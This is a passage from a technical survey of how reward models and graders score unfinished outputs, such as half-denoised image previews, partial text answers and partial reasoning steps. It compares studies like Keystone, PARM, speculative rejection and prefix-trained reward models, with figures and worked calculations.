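A grader that is good at choosing between images may still miss details of the prompt. In another test, the graders picked the correct caption for a half-denoised image from five candidates, four of which contained a deliberate error, such as a wrong colour or number. NoisyCLIP was right 50.6% of the time. The original CLIP was right 14.5% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. The retrained SigLIP scored 19.4%, even though it was slightly better than NoisyCLIP at choosing between images.

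### Generators that need only a few steps

The loss is much smaller for some generators. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that can produce an image in one to four steps. Using four reward models and 128 samples, it compared the scores of previews after one, two, four and eight steps with those of actual images made in the same number of steps. After one step the two are identical, because the preview is the output. After more steps, the average scores differed little. The largest gap relative to the spread of scores was in the Aesthetic Score after four steps, where previews averaged 6.01 and actual outputs 5.89, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. For ImageReward, the averages never differed by more than 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 1.

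Half-denoised images are easier to grade when the generator is trained to work in fewer steps. SD-Turbo was trained to turn heavy noise into a convincing picture in one step, with a second network penalising outputs that don't look real. Its early previews are therefore sharp, unlike those of an ordinary diffusion model, and resemble the finished images that reward models are trained on.

However, the test compares only average scores, and two sets of scores can have the same average while ranking the images in completely different orders. Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that rankings should hold because reward models respond smoothly to small changes in the latent, but even a smooth response can swap two images whose scores are close. The test also compares a preview after four steps with the output of a four-step run, so it shows that the preview looks finished but not that it predicts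 what a longer run would produce.

Accurate early scores are also less useful here. Abandoning a four-step image after the first step saves at most three steps, and Yu and colleagues point out that decoding previews takes a considerable share of the total computation when there are so few steps.

### Agreement with a reward model or with people?

Most of these tests compare an early score with another automated score. Yu and colleagues measure agreement with the same reward model's final ranking, Ramos and colleagues rely mainly on VQAScore, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues compare reward models' scores with each other. DRM is the main exception because its test uses human preferences.

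A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. PickScore agrees with people on 65.6% of HPDv3 pairs when the images are finished. Suppose its early scores agree with its own final scores on 62.9% of pairs, the figure for step 7, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The early score then agrees with people when both comparisons are right or both are wrong:

0.629 × 0.656 + 0.371 × 0.344 = 0.54

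Using the retrained figure of 70.5% gives 0.56. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because pairs with a clear winner are easy to judge at both stages, but they would still be far below 70.5%.

An early grader retrained on a reward model's final scores also picks up that model's faults. The failures Yu and colleagues report include selected images with overly complex backgrounds or people with oversized heads, and a prompt for a bed frame with no mattress also went wrong. An early grader that predicted the final scores perfectly would make the same choices.

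In one small test by Ramos and colleagues, annotators compared 100 pairs of images, each with one image selected by NoisyCLIP and one by the original CLIP at step 20. They preferred NoisyCLIP's choice in 61.3% of the comparisons that were not ties. With so few pairs, the standard error is at least 5 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test also doesn't measure how many better images people would have found by waiting until the end, because both selections came from the same early step.

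## Is the fault in the unfinished image or in the judge?

If a grader misjudges a blurry preview, trying another grader on the same preview can show whether the answer was visible. Fan and colleagues did this in November 2026 with Keystone, which has a general-purpose judge, not trained on previews, answer questions about each one. On counting and position, Keystone ranked previews taken a fifth of the way through generation more accurately than two standard reward models ranked the finished images.

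The main tests use GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts. An object detector checks whether each finished image has the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, and marks it correct or wrong. The early scores therefore have to predict the detector's result rather than a reward model's later score.

### When the layout settles

Fan and colleagues first looked for the steps that decide whether an image will be correct. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a 10-step sampler that adds fresh noise as it goes, and proceeded as follows:

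1. Run the sampler up to a chosen step.
2. Make six copies, and give each copy its own random noise at that step only.
3. Finish all six copies with the same noise at every later step.
4. Check whether the detector gives all six finished images the same verdict.

The copies differ only in the noise at the chosen step, so that noise must cause any difference in the verdicts. The team repeated this for 40 combinations of prompt and starting noise. The verdicts differed within 29 of the 40 groups of copies when the noise varied at step 1, within 26 at step 2, and within at most 17 at each of steps 3 to 7.

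The first steps therefore matter most, but 17 of 40 groups is still a lot, so later noise can also change the result. The count doesn't show how many images change, because a group where one image differs counts the same as a group that splits three to three.

The second half of the probe asks from which step a judge can tell how the image will end. Here the team used a deterministic 40-step sampler, so the variance ceiling did not limit early accuracy. For candidates for the same prompt, one correct and one wrong when finished, the pair accuracies were:

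| | Counting, step 8 | Counting, finished | Position, step 8 | Position, finished | Colours, step 8 | Colours, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| VQAScore | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

On counting, ImageReward's advantage over guessing falls from 0.22 on finished images to 0.02 on previews, while Keystone's falls only from 0.43 to 0.36. Both graded the same previews, so the number of objects was usually visible and ImageReward failed to use it. Blur can't explain HPSv2.1's result on position, because that grader scores no better than 0.52 even on finished images. The previews do hide some information, though, since Keystone also loses 0.07 on counting and 0.10 on position.

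Keystone is much weaker on colour. It gets 0.62 on prompts for one coloured object and 0.57 on colour attribution, where two objects must each have their own colour. Most of the difficulty with single colours isn't due to blur, because Keystone gets only 0.68 even on the finished images.

The results in the table come from development prompts, which Fan and colleagues also used to choose their settings. On the official test prompts, Keystone's accuracy at step 8 was 0.84 for counting and 0.79 for position, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for ImageReward. Keystone still leads, but 0.79 is probably a better estimate of its accuracy on position than 0.87.

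### How the prompt becomes a score

Keystone's judge is Jev, a commercial model that answers a list of questions about an image in one call and gives a probability for each possible answer. The questions depend on what the prompt asks for:

- **Presence:** is there at least one of the object?
- **Number:** are there exactly n of them, and are there n + 1 or more?
- **Colour:** is the object the requested colour? When two objects need different colours, the judge instead picks each one's colour from a list.
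- **Position:** is one object to the left of the other, for example? The judge also draws a box around each object.

The whole image gets the lowest of the resulting scores. This makes sense because one failure is enough to make the image wrong. If Keystone averaged the scores, a very clear dog could make up for a missing cat.

"A photo of four bananas" produces two questions, whether there are exactly four bananas and whether there are five or more. The answer to the second should be no, so Keystone subtracts its probability from 1. Suppose the judge gives "exactly four" a probability of 0.75 and "five or more" a probability of 0.15. The two scores are 0.75 and 0.85, and the preview gets 0.75. For another preview with an extra yellow smudge, the probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.65, which makes the scores 0.30 and 0.35, and that preview gets 0.30.

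Fan and colleagues ran this prompt with eight candidates. The two with the highest scores at step 8 ended up correct, and the two with the lowest ended up wrong. Between the best and worst of these four, ImageReward gave the wrong image the higher score up to step 8, and HPSv2.1's ranking switched back and forth. They chose this prompt because its scores separated the good candidates from the bad ones most widely, so it shows the method at its best.

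For position, Keystone averages the lowest yes-or-no score with a score based on the two boxes. The box-based score uses GenEval's own rule for deciding whether one object is to the left of another, which may give Keystone an advantage on this benchmark.

### Separating the judge from the questions

Keystone changes both the model that grades and the questions it answers. To separate the two effects, Fan and colleagues also asked Jev a single question about each preview, whether it showed everything in the prompt. On the test prompts, averaged over all categories, pair accuracy at step 8 was 0.57 for HPSv2.1, 0.67 for Jev with the single question and 0.70 for Jev with the full set of questions. About three quarters of the improvement over HPSv2.1 came from changing the judge. The detailed questions helped most on position, where they raised the accuracy of the images chosen by pruning from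 0.51 to 0.57.

Asking a question isn't enough by itself, because VQAScore does that too and was much less accurate on previews than Keystone.

Other general models could also judge unfinished images. On a quarter of the test images, Jev scored 0.71 when it answered only the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B both scored 0.67, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.64. Their ranking is uncertain because the three models that the team used through an API had to answer in whole percentages, which produced ties in 5% to 20% of pairs. All of them still scored higher than ImageReward (0.56) and HPSv2.1 (0.57) did on the full test set.

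The difference was smaller with Sana-0.6B, another image generator. The team took its previews at step 8 of 20, later in the process, and compared candidates that had shared their first two steps. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.70 on previews and 0.72 on finished images, while ImageReward scored 0.65 and 0.66. ImageReward was the weaker grader here too, but its score was only 0.01 lower on previews. How poorly a reward model grades previews therefore seems to depend on the generator and the step.

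Fan and colleagues also ran GenEval's own detector on the Sana previews. It scored 0.67, although on finished images it is right by definition because its verdicts are used as the correct answers. This partly supports *Visual-CoG* (2025), which argues that intermediate images are too blurry or incomplete for detectors to give reliable feedback. But some of the detector's errors were unavoidable, because Sana's sampler was still adding noise after step 8. Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better than the detector on the same previews, so a judge may be a better choice for early grading.

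### What early judging buys

On the GenEval test prompts, Fan and colleagues compared best-of-N with their pruning schedule, which cuts eight candidates to two by step 16:

| Method | Network evaluations per image | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 40 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-4, VQAScore | 160 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-4, Keystone | 160 | 0.79 |
| Pruning, ImageReward | 144 | 0.75 |
| Pruning, VQAScore | 144 | 0.77 |
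| Pruning, Keystone questions with Qwen3-VL-8B | 144 | 0.81 |
| Pruning, Keystone | 144 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-8, Keystone | 320 | 0.82 |

Pruning with Keystone beats best-of-4 with VQAScore by 0.06. About half of that gain comes from Keystone being a better grader of finished images, which raises best-of-4 from 0.76 to 0.79, and the other half comes from grading early. Pruning is also as accurate as finishing all eight images and using Keystone to pick one, so deciding early loses almost no accuracy. With ImageReward as the grader, pruning and best-of-4 both score 0.75.

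There is still room for a better grader. If GenEval's detector chose among the same eight finished images, accuracy would be 0.90.

A second search method uses extra computation only when the first preview looks bad. It runs one candidate to step 16 and finishes it if Keystone's score is at least 0.85, for a total of 40 evaluations. Otherwise it runs five more candidates to step 16 and finishes the best of the six, for a total of 6 × 16 + 24 = 120. It needed the extra candidates for 42% of images, so it averaged about 73 evaluations per image. Its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for best-of-2 with the same grader at 80 evaluations.

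These figures leave out the judge's cost and delay. Pruning makes 14 calls to Jev per image, which cost about a tenth of a cent in total. The delay may matter more, because the median call took 8.4 seconds and pruning has to wait for three rounds of calls, or about 25 seconds. A judge that runs locally could be faster.

The gains are smaller on benchmarks other than GenEval. Averaged over four image generators, pruning with Keystone scored 0.77 on GenEval, against 0.71 for best-of-4 with the strongest other grader. On T2I-CompBench, which also tests objects and their properties, the scores were 0.74 and 0.71. On GenAI-Bench, which is scored with VQAScore, they were 0.80 and 0.78. Keystone's fit with GenEval's rules may explain part of the larger gain there, but not all of the improvement.

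### Why judging every step can fail

An earlier study, *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that judging unfinished images was hardly worthwhile. The images came from Show-o, a model that builds an image out of tokens over 18 steps. To judge them, the researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether each image accurately represented the prompt.

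A single image from Show-o scored 0.53 on GenEval. When the judge chose among 20 finished images, the score rose to 0.61. When the judge instead chose the best candidate at every step and generation continued from it, the score stayed at 0.53. Fine-tuning the judge raised the scores to 0.63 for finished images and 0.55 for step-by-step selection.

Guo and colleagues give two reasons why unfinished images are hard to judge. At early steps, Show-o has filled in only part of the image, and the rest is too blurry to judge. At late steps, the candidates look so similar that there is little basis for choosing between them.

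The training labels may have added to the problem. To label a partial image, the team finished it four ways and marked it as good if any of the results was good. A partial image whose completions each had a 20% chance of being good would therefore be marked good 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Such labels can identify hopeless images, but they are little help in choosing the better of two promising ones.

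A misjudgment also does much more damage under this selection rule than under pruning. The rule keeps one candidate at the first step and discards the other 19, when the judge has the least information, whereas Keystone's schedule discards nothing until step 8 of 40 and then keeps half. The poor result therefore doesn't show that unfinished images contain too little information.

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is a grader called PARM, which is trained to do three things:

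1. **Check clarity.** At each step, decide whether the image is clear enough to judge. If it isn't, continue without scoring it.
2. **Assess potential.** Once the image is clear, decide whether it can still become a good final image. If not, stop generating it.
3. **Choose a winner.** Finish the remaining candidates and pick the best. If none remain, choose the path that the grader was least sure about rejecting.

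Show-o's images usually become clear between steps 8 and 12. The team used this to label the training data for the first task, marking images before step 10 as unclear and those after step 11 as clear.

PARM raised the GenEval score to 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the fine-tuned judge of finished images. It also did better with two models that generate image tokens in a fixed order, scoring 0.46 against 0.39 with LlamaGen and 0.91 against 0.89 with Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement may come from PARM's larger training set (400,000 examples against 288,000). Still, the results suggest that early judging can help when the grader can postpone its judgment.

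### Layout and appearance

Separate evidence suggests that previews show the layout early. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, trained a network to predict whether each object in the prompt would appear in the finished image. Its inputs are the preview, the object's name and an attention map, which shows where the image generator responds to that name.

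With Stable Diffusion 2 and 50 denoising steps, the network caught 50% of missing objects at step 5, 64% at step 16 and 77% at step 25. At those steps, it correctly passed 90%, 94% and 93% of the objects that did appear. The preview supplied most of the useful visual information. At step 25, removing the preview lowered the share of missing objects caught from 77% to 62%, while removing the attention map lowered it only to 75%. Removing the object's name reduced performance the most, which fits Keystone's use of questions about specific objects.

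These errors add up when a prompt contains several objects, because the method restarts the image if the network predicts that any of them will be missing. If the errors are independent, a complete image with four objects passes at step 25 with probability 0.934⁴, or 76%, so the method would restart about a quarter of such images. Keystone's lowest-answer rule has the same weakness.

Stopping early can be worthwhile even when the predictions are fairly poor. In simulations by Betti and colleagues, checking at step 5 reduced the time needed to get a complete image by 38%, while checking at step 25 reduced it by only 14%. The later check was more accurate, but by then each failed image had already used half of its steps.

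The same approach works for position. When the network also predicted where each object would end up, the share of TokenCompose images with the requested arrangement rose from 50.0% to 67.5%, counting only images that contained both objects. TokenCompose is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion.

None of this shows that a grader can judge fine detail or aesthetic quality early. Fan and colleagues say Keystone works partly because its questions don't depend on texture or sharp edges, which early previews lack. Noise-aware graders can predict people's overall preferences from noisy latents, but those preferences also depend on layout and how well the image matches the prompt.

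The best evidence for early aesthetic grading comes from *Diffusion Probe*, by Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained a small network to predict the final image's score from attention maps, not from a preview. At step 5 of 25 with the FLUX generator, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with an automated aesthetic score. But the correlation pools images from different prompts, and the team chose test images that covered a wide range of quality, so a network could do well by learning which prompts tend to produce attractive pictures.

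Choosing among images for the same prompt is harder. When Cui and colleagues used their network to choose one of ten starting noises, the average aesthetic score rose only from 5.67 to 5.79 with FLUX, and from 5.13 to 5.43 with SDXL. They had trained this version to predict ImageReward's score, so a network trained on aesthetics might do better. They didn't report the score from choosing the best of the ten finished images, which would show how much improvement was possible. A clearer test would compare candidates with the same prompt and nearly the same layout that differ in how attractive they are when finished.

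## Do graders built for whole answers work on half-written text?

Every word of a half-written answer will also be in the finished text, but the answer is still unusual input for a reward model trained on complete ones, since it may stop mid-sentence or just before the main point. Studies disagree about how well such a model's early scores predict its final ones. In 2024, one team built a fast search method that relies on the correlation between the two, while another team found almost no correlation.

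### The conflicting measurements

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, collected 1,000 answers to a prompt asking how to hack into someone's bank account and scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. The best finished answer, a refusal, scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end. An answer that started to explain what hackers do went from −1.88 to −0.50. Dropping every answer that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the best one and saved about 85% of the tokens, although nobody can know the right threshold in advance. Early and final scores also tended to rise together when the team calculated the correlation separately for each of 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

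Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, cut the text where the language model becomes very uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new idea begins. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. Scores at these cuts correlated more strongly with the final score than scores at other cuts did. The correlation also grew stronger as the prefix lengthened from a quarter to three quarters of the answer.

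*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored the first third of answers up to 192 tokens long and found "barely any correlation" with the scores of the full answers. Cutting at the end of a complete segment, as Li and colleagues do, helped only slightly. However, this test used only one AlpacaFarm prompt.

The clearest figures come from *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., October 2025), which generated answers of up to 128 tokens to 50 HH-RLHF prompts and scored them after each block of 32 tokens. The Pearson correlation between the partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the share of answer pairs already in their final order rose from 71% to 92%.

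| | Text scored | Prompts | Correlation with final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | First 256 tokens | 100, each measured separately | Positive |
| Li and colleagues | A quarter to three quarters | HH-RLHF | Positive, rising with length |
| Qiu and colleagues | First third, at most 64 tokens | 1 | "Barely any" |
| Quamar and colleagues | First 32 of up to 128 tokens | 50 | 0.51 |
| Quamar and colleagues | First 96 of up to 128 tokens | 50 | 0.97 |

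### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much of the answer the reward model had already read. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, give a simple rule for this. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of independent contributions from its L tokens, all with the same variance v. The score of the first τ tokens shares exactly those τ contributions with the final score, so the correlation is

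τv / (√(τv) × √(Lv)) = √(τ/L)

For a quarter of the answer, this model gives a correlation of 0.5, almost exactly what Quamar and colleagues measured after the first block. For three quarters it gives 0.87, somewhat below their 0.97. The early score in this model only adds up what is already there, without any forecast, so a high correlation after the third block is weak evidence that a reward model can tell how an answer will end. Some answers may also have finished before the limit, which would make their early and final scores identical.

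After a third of the answer the rule gives 0.58, so the early cut alone doesn't explain why Qiu and colleagues found almost nothing.

A correlation between early and final scores can also come from differences between prompts. Reward models give systematically higher scores on some prompts than on others, and these differences are visible from the first few words. Suppose the prompt accounts for three quarters of the variance in both scores, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt is only 0.1. Pooling all the answers then gives a correlation of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.78. Only the 0.1 matters for best-of-N, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each prompt separately. Li and colleagues' result covers a whole dataset and probably mixes prompts, and Quamar and colleagues don't say whether they pooled prompts.

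The choice of reward model may also matter, but it can't easily explain why Li and colleagues disagree with Qiu and colleagues. Both groups followed the same set-up and used reward models based on LLaMA-7B.

The score can change a lot depending on where the text stops. Qiu and colleagues tracked a reward model's score for an answer about estimating variance, sentence by sentence. The score fell by 6.13 when the text reached "you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 soon afterwards, when the answer began to explain the symbols. A complete answer that promised a formula and then stopped would deserve a low score, so the drop may have been right for a finished answer but wrong for one still being written.

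This supports cutting where a thought ends, but the exact method seems less important. When Li and colleagues cut at every full stop, GPT-4 rated the answers 7.80 out of 10, compared with 7.66 when they cut based on uncertainty. Cutting at full stops needed about 55% more calls to the language model, so the main advantage of the uncertainty rule is speed.

Li and colleagues also found that longer prefixes score higher on average, so their method raises its acceptance threshold as the answer grows. This matters whenever a search compares texts that are not equally complete. In Sun and colleagues' method, for example, a short finished answer is compared with long unfinished ones and may score higher only because it is complete.

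### How much correlation does pruning need?

When there are many candidates, early scores can be useful for pruning even if they correlate only modestly with final scores. Suppose a model starts 1,000 answers, finishes the 100 with the highest early scores and returns the best of those. If all scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 finished answers averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 chosen at random averages 2.5. Pruning from 1,000 to 100 gives about 3.1 if the correlation between early and final scores is 0.5, and about 2.8 if it is 0.2.

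Speculative rejection, Sun and colleagues' method, starts as many answers as possible on one GPU, up to several thousand. Whenever memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished answers with a reward model and drops the lowest-scoring ones, often half of them. With Llama-3-8B as the generator, one GPU reached final scores that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. Averaged over three generators, GPT-4-Turbo preferred speculative rejection to best-of-120 66% of the time and best-of-3,840 to best-of-120 63% of the time, so the gain wasn't limited to the reward model's own score.

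Qiu and colleagues tested the same method at equal compute and found no advantage over best-of-N. GPT-4 preferred the method's answers 49.7% of the time. However, they started only 19 answers and dropped 30% of them, using compute that could have produced 16 complete answers. Even perfect pruning gains very little from three extra candidates, so their result is weak evidence about early scores.

Quamar and colleagues provide another kind of evidence that early scores are useful. Their method generates several versions of each block, keeps the best and continues from it. It can divide 120 samples evenly among four blocks, front-load them as 64, 32, 16 and 8, or back-load them in the reverse order. If scores on the first block were mostly noise, front-loading would waste most of the samples. But front-loading had the highest win rate in a beam-search version with Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, at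 82.2%, against 78.5% for an even split and 75.3% for back-loading.

But harmlessness is relatively easy to grade from unfinished text, because the first few words often determine whether the model will refuse. Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that later text may matter more in other tasks, such as a story with a plot twist or a program that needs a correct final return statement.

### Training on prefixes

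A reward model may give unfinished answers any score, because standard training compares only complete ones. Rashid and colleagues proved this and gave an extreme example in which every token scores zero except the last, which gets the whole score. A search using such a model would have no guidance until the final token.

The theorem describes what training permits, but real reward models usually do better. A correlation of 0.51 after 32 tokens would be impossible if all the reward came at the end. Presumably a network that has learned to recognise a clear explanation or a polite refusal can often recognise half of one.

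Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to cut both answers in each preference pair to the same length, keep the original label and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two prefixes. They do this for a random sample of lengths. Many of these labels look wrong, since the better answer may have the worse opening, but with enough data the errors average out. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

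σ(r(prefix A) − r(prefix B)) = the probability that an answer starting with A beats one starting with B

If answers that start with prefix A beat answers that start with prefix B 70% of the time, the gap between the two prefixes' scores should be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A prefix's score is then a forecast of how well answers that start with it will do, based on the answers in the preference data.

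The benefit of training on prefixes depended on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, guiding each token with a reward model trained on whole answers gave an average final score of 1.57, as measured by a separate reward model. Training on prefixes raised it to 2.36, slightly above the 2.2 of best-of-10, which generates ten complete answers and then chooses one. Part of that gain came from sampling tokens, since a version that always took the top-scoring token scored 2.06. On HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, training on prefixes raised the score only from −0.97 to −0.88, with standard errors of about 0.19, while best-of-10 reached 0.17.

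In a more recent experiment by Nikulkov, training the intermediate scores raised pair accuracy on half-answers by almost 29 percentage points, which suggests that larger improvements are possible.

Qiu and colleagues get partial scores from a different kind of model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Comparing the trained model π* with the original π then gives a score for every token, and Qiu and colleagues add these up with more weight on early tokens:

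score = Σₖ (1/k) log( π*(token k) / π(token k) )

Qiu and colleagues pruned a tree of partial answers using a score that rises with each token that preference training made more likely. An ordinary reward model then made the final choice. GPT-4 preferred the result to that of best-of-N 63.6% of the time with a limit of 192 tokens. When the ordinary reward model also did the pruning, the figure was 50.5%, with a standard error of 2.9 points.

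The advantage shrank as answers got longer. At 768 tokens, the win rate was 51.3% with one DPO model and 58.2% with another. The score can compare only prefixes of the same length, and it depends on a well-trained DPO model.

### The average continuation or the best one?

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised their own earlier remedy and other methods that score a prefix by the average reward of its continuations. In their example, half the continuations of one prefix get a reward of 6 and half get −6, so the average is 0. Every continuation of a second prefix gets 4. A grader trained on averages scores the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

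They argue that the purpose of guidance is to improve on the language model, so a prefix shouldn't lose value because that model often continues it badly. They therefore train the value V of a prefix to equal the value of its best extension:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix + next token)

Applied repeatedly, this gives the prefix the reward of the best complete answer that can follow it.

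Whether this is the right target depends on how much searching comes afterwards. If the language model writes just one continuation without guidance, the second prefix is better, because its expected reward is 4 and the first prefix's is 0. If the model writes N continuations of the first prefix and keeps the best, the expected reward is 6 − 12/2ᴺ. That is 3 for two continuations and 4.5 for three, so the first prefix is better from three onwards.

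The best possible continuation is also an extreme standard. A model could follow almost any bad opening with an apology and an excellent answer, however unlikely that is, so nearly all prefixes would have the same value. Taking the maximum of imperfect scores also tends to select ones that are too high. A target between the two seems more sensible, such as the expected best score among as many continuations as the search will try.

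The 2025 paper's method also speeds up guidance by scoring every possible next token in one pass. This cut the average time for a Reddit summary from 19.4 seconds to about 3 seconds. A grader trained on averages could use the same design.

### Rejecting a reasoning step before it ends

Process reward models already score unfinished solutions, but they normally wait until the end of a step. Cheshmi and colleagues ask whether they can score part of a step as well. Their search keeps N partial solutions and repeats the following:

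1. Write the first τ tokens of the next step for each solution, where τ is 32, 64 or 128.
2. Score these fragments with the PRM and keep the best quarter.
3. Finish the step for the solutions that remain.
4. Make four continuations of each, which brings the number back to N.

Fragments take less memory than complete steps, so the first stage can also use larger batches.

The method assumes that the score at the end of the step is an increasing function of the early score, plus random noise. It also assumes that the solution with the best final score has the highest expected early score. Let Δ be the smallest gap between that expected score and any other solution's, and let σ measure the noise. Cheshmi and colleagues then show that

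probability of rejecting the best solution ≤ (N − 1) exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

The bound falls quickly as the gap grows, but it is weak for realistic gaps. With 16 solutions and a gap equal to σ, the bound is 15 × 0.78, or about 11.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only when the gap exceeds 3.3σ, and below 1% only when the gap exceeds 5.4σ. Many solutions will be closer together than that, although losing the best of several nearly equal solutions does little harm. The length τ doesn't appear in the formula, so waiting for more tokens improves the guarantee only if it widens the gap relative to the noise.

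The PRM's score partway through a step correlates strongly with its score at the end of that step, at over 0.78 after 32 tokens and over 0.9 after 64. However, the solution may still have many steps to go after that. By the square-root rule, a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens corresponds to a step of about 53 tokens. If typical steps are that short, a 64-token fragment will often contain the whole step.

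The accuracy of the final answers is better evidence. Cheshmi and colleagues tested two 3-billion-parameter language models on three sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM, early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without reducing accuracy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the factor was 1.5 to 4. So partial-step scores were good enough for this kind of search, although the theoretical guarantee is too weak to explain why.

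### Text that a model fills in out of order

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in varying order rather than left to right, so a half-finished text has gaps throughout. A grader built for complete text can't score it until something fills the gaps.

At each denoising step, the model gives a probability for every possible word in every blank. One way to complete the text is to draw a word for each blank independently. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored such completions with a grader of grammatical acceptability and found that the scores varied widely across steps. A search that prunes on a single random completion may therefore discard a good candidate because of one unlucky draw. Averaging over many completions would help but takes more computation.

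Their alternative is to put the most probable word in every blank and score the result once. This removes the randomness, and the paper proves a limit on the error it introduces:

|average score of random completions − score of the most probable words| ≤ β × Σ (1 − probability of the top word)

The sum is over the blanks, and β is the most that changing one word can change the score. If ten blanks remain, each with a top probability of 0.9, the sum is 1. The limit is then tight for a score that changes little with each word, but almost useless for grammar, where one wrong word can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable.

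Removing a source of randomness can also leave a consistent error. Suppose the text is "___ ___ late" and the model would finish it with one of three grammatical pairs: "they are" with probability 0.4, "she is" with 0.3 or "he is" with 0.3. The method fills each blank with its most probable word, which is "they" (0.4) for the first and "is" (0.6) for the second, so it scores "they is late" every time. Drawing the two words independently would produce a grammatical pair 52% of the time. The theorem compares the method with those independent draws, but the model itself would fill one blank and then adjust its prediction for the other.

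Early image previews have a similar problem because they average several possible pictures into one that the model may never produce. Words can't be averaged, so early text previews combine pieces of different sentences. Both problems should fade as the output nears completion and fewer alternatives remain.

At equal compute, the search produced better scores than best-of-N for fluency, grammar, sentiment and toxicity, especially when the compute budget was small. But it also used a new way of generating varied candidates, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the scoring rule.

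## What does the score of a reasoning step measure?

Whether a PRM's score for a step measures correctness or the chance of success depends mainly on its training labels. The first PRMs learned from people who read solutions and marked the mistakes. Many later ones learned from sampled completions, which cost much less than human labels but measure the chance of success rather than correctness.

### Labels from people

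In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an early PRM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it was labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". The team dropped about 20% of the data because some annotators disagreed with others too often or the problem was ambiguous. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

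Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model on outcomes, labelling every step in a solution by whether its final answer was right. The two graders were about equally good at picking a final answer from 96 attempts, with error rates of 14.8% for the outcome-trained model and 14.1% for the PRM. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to such problems, but the result suggests that training labels don't completely determine what a grader learns to measure.

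*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger scale and harder problems, from a set called MATH. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked steps as positive, neutral or negative and, for most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. To avoid spending their time on obvious errors, the team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the annotators, this selection made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

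When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the gap between them may not be due only to the type of label. But graders trained on step labels also did better in smaller experiments where both kinds of grader were trained on the same solutions.

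Even human labels don't measure correctness alone. Uesato and colleagues also counted a step as a major mistake if it made the right answer unreachable "without undoing that step", so the label depends partly on what could come next. In PRM800K, labelers could mark a true step as negative because it was unreasonable. Human labels also contain errors. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%.

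### Labels from completions

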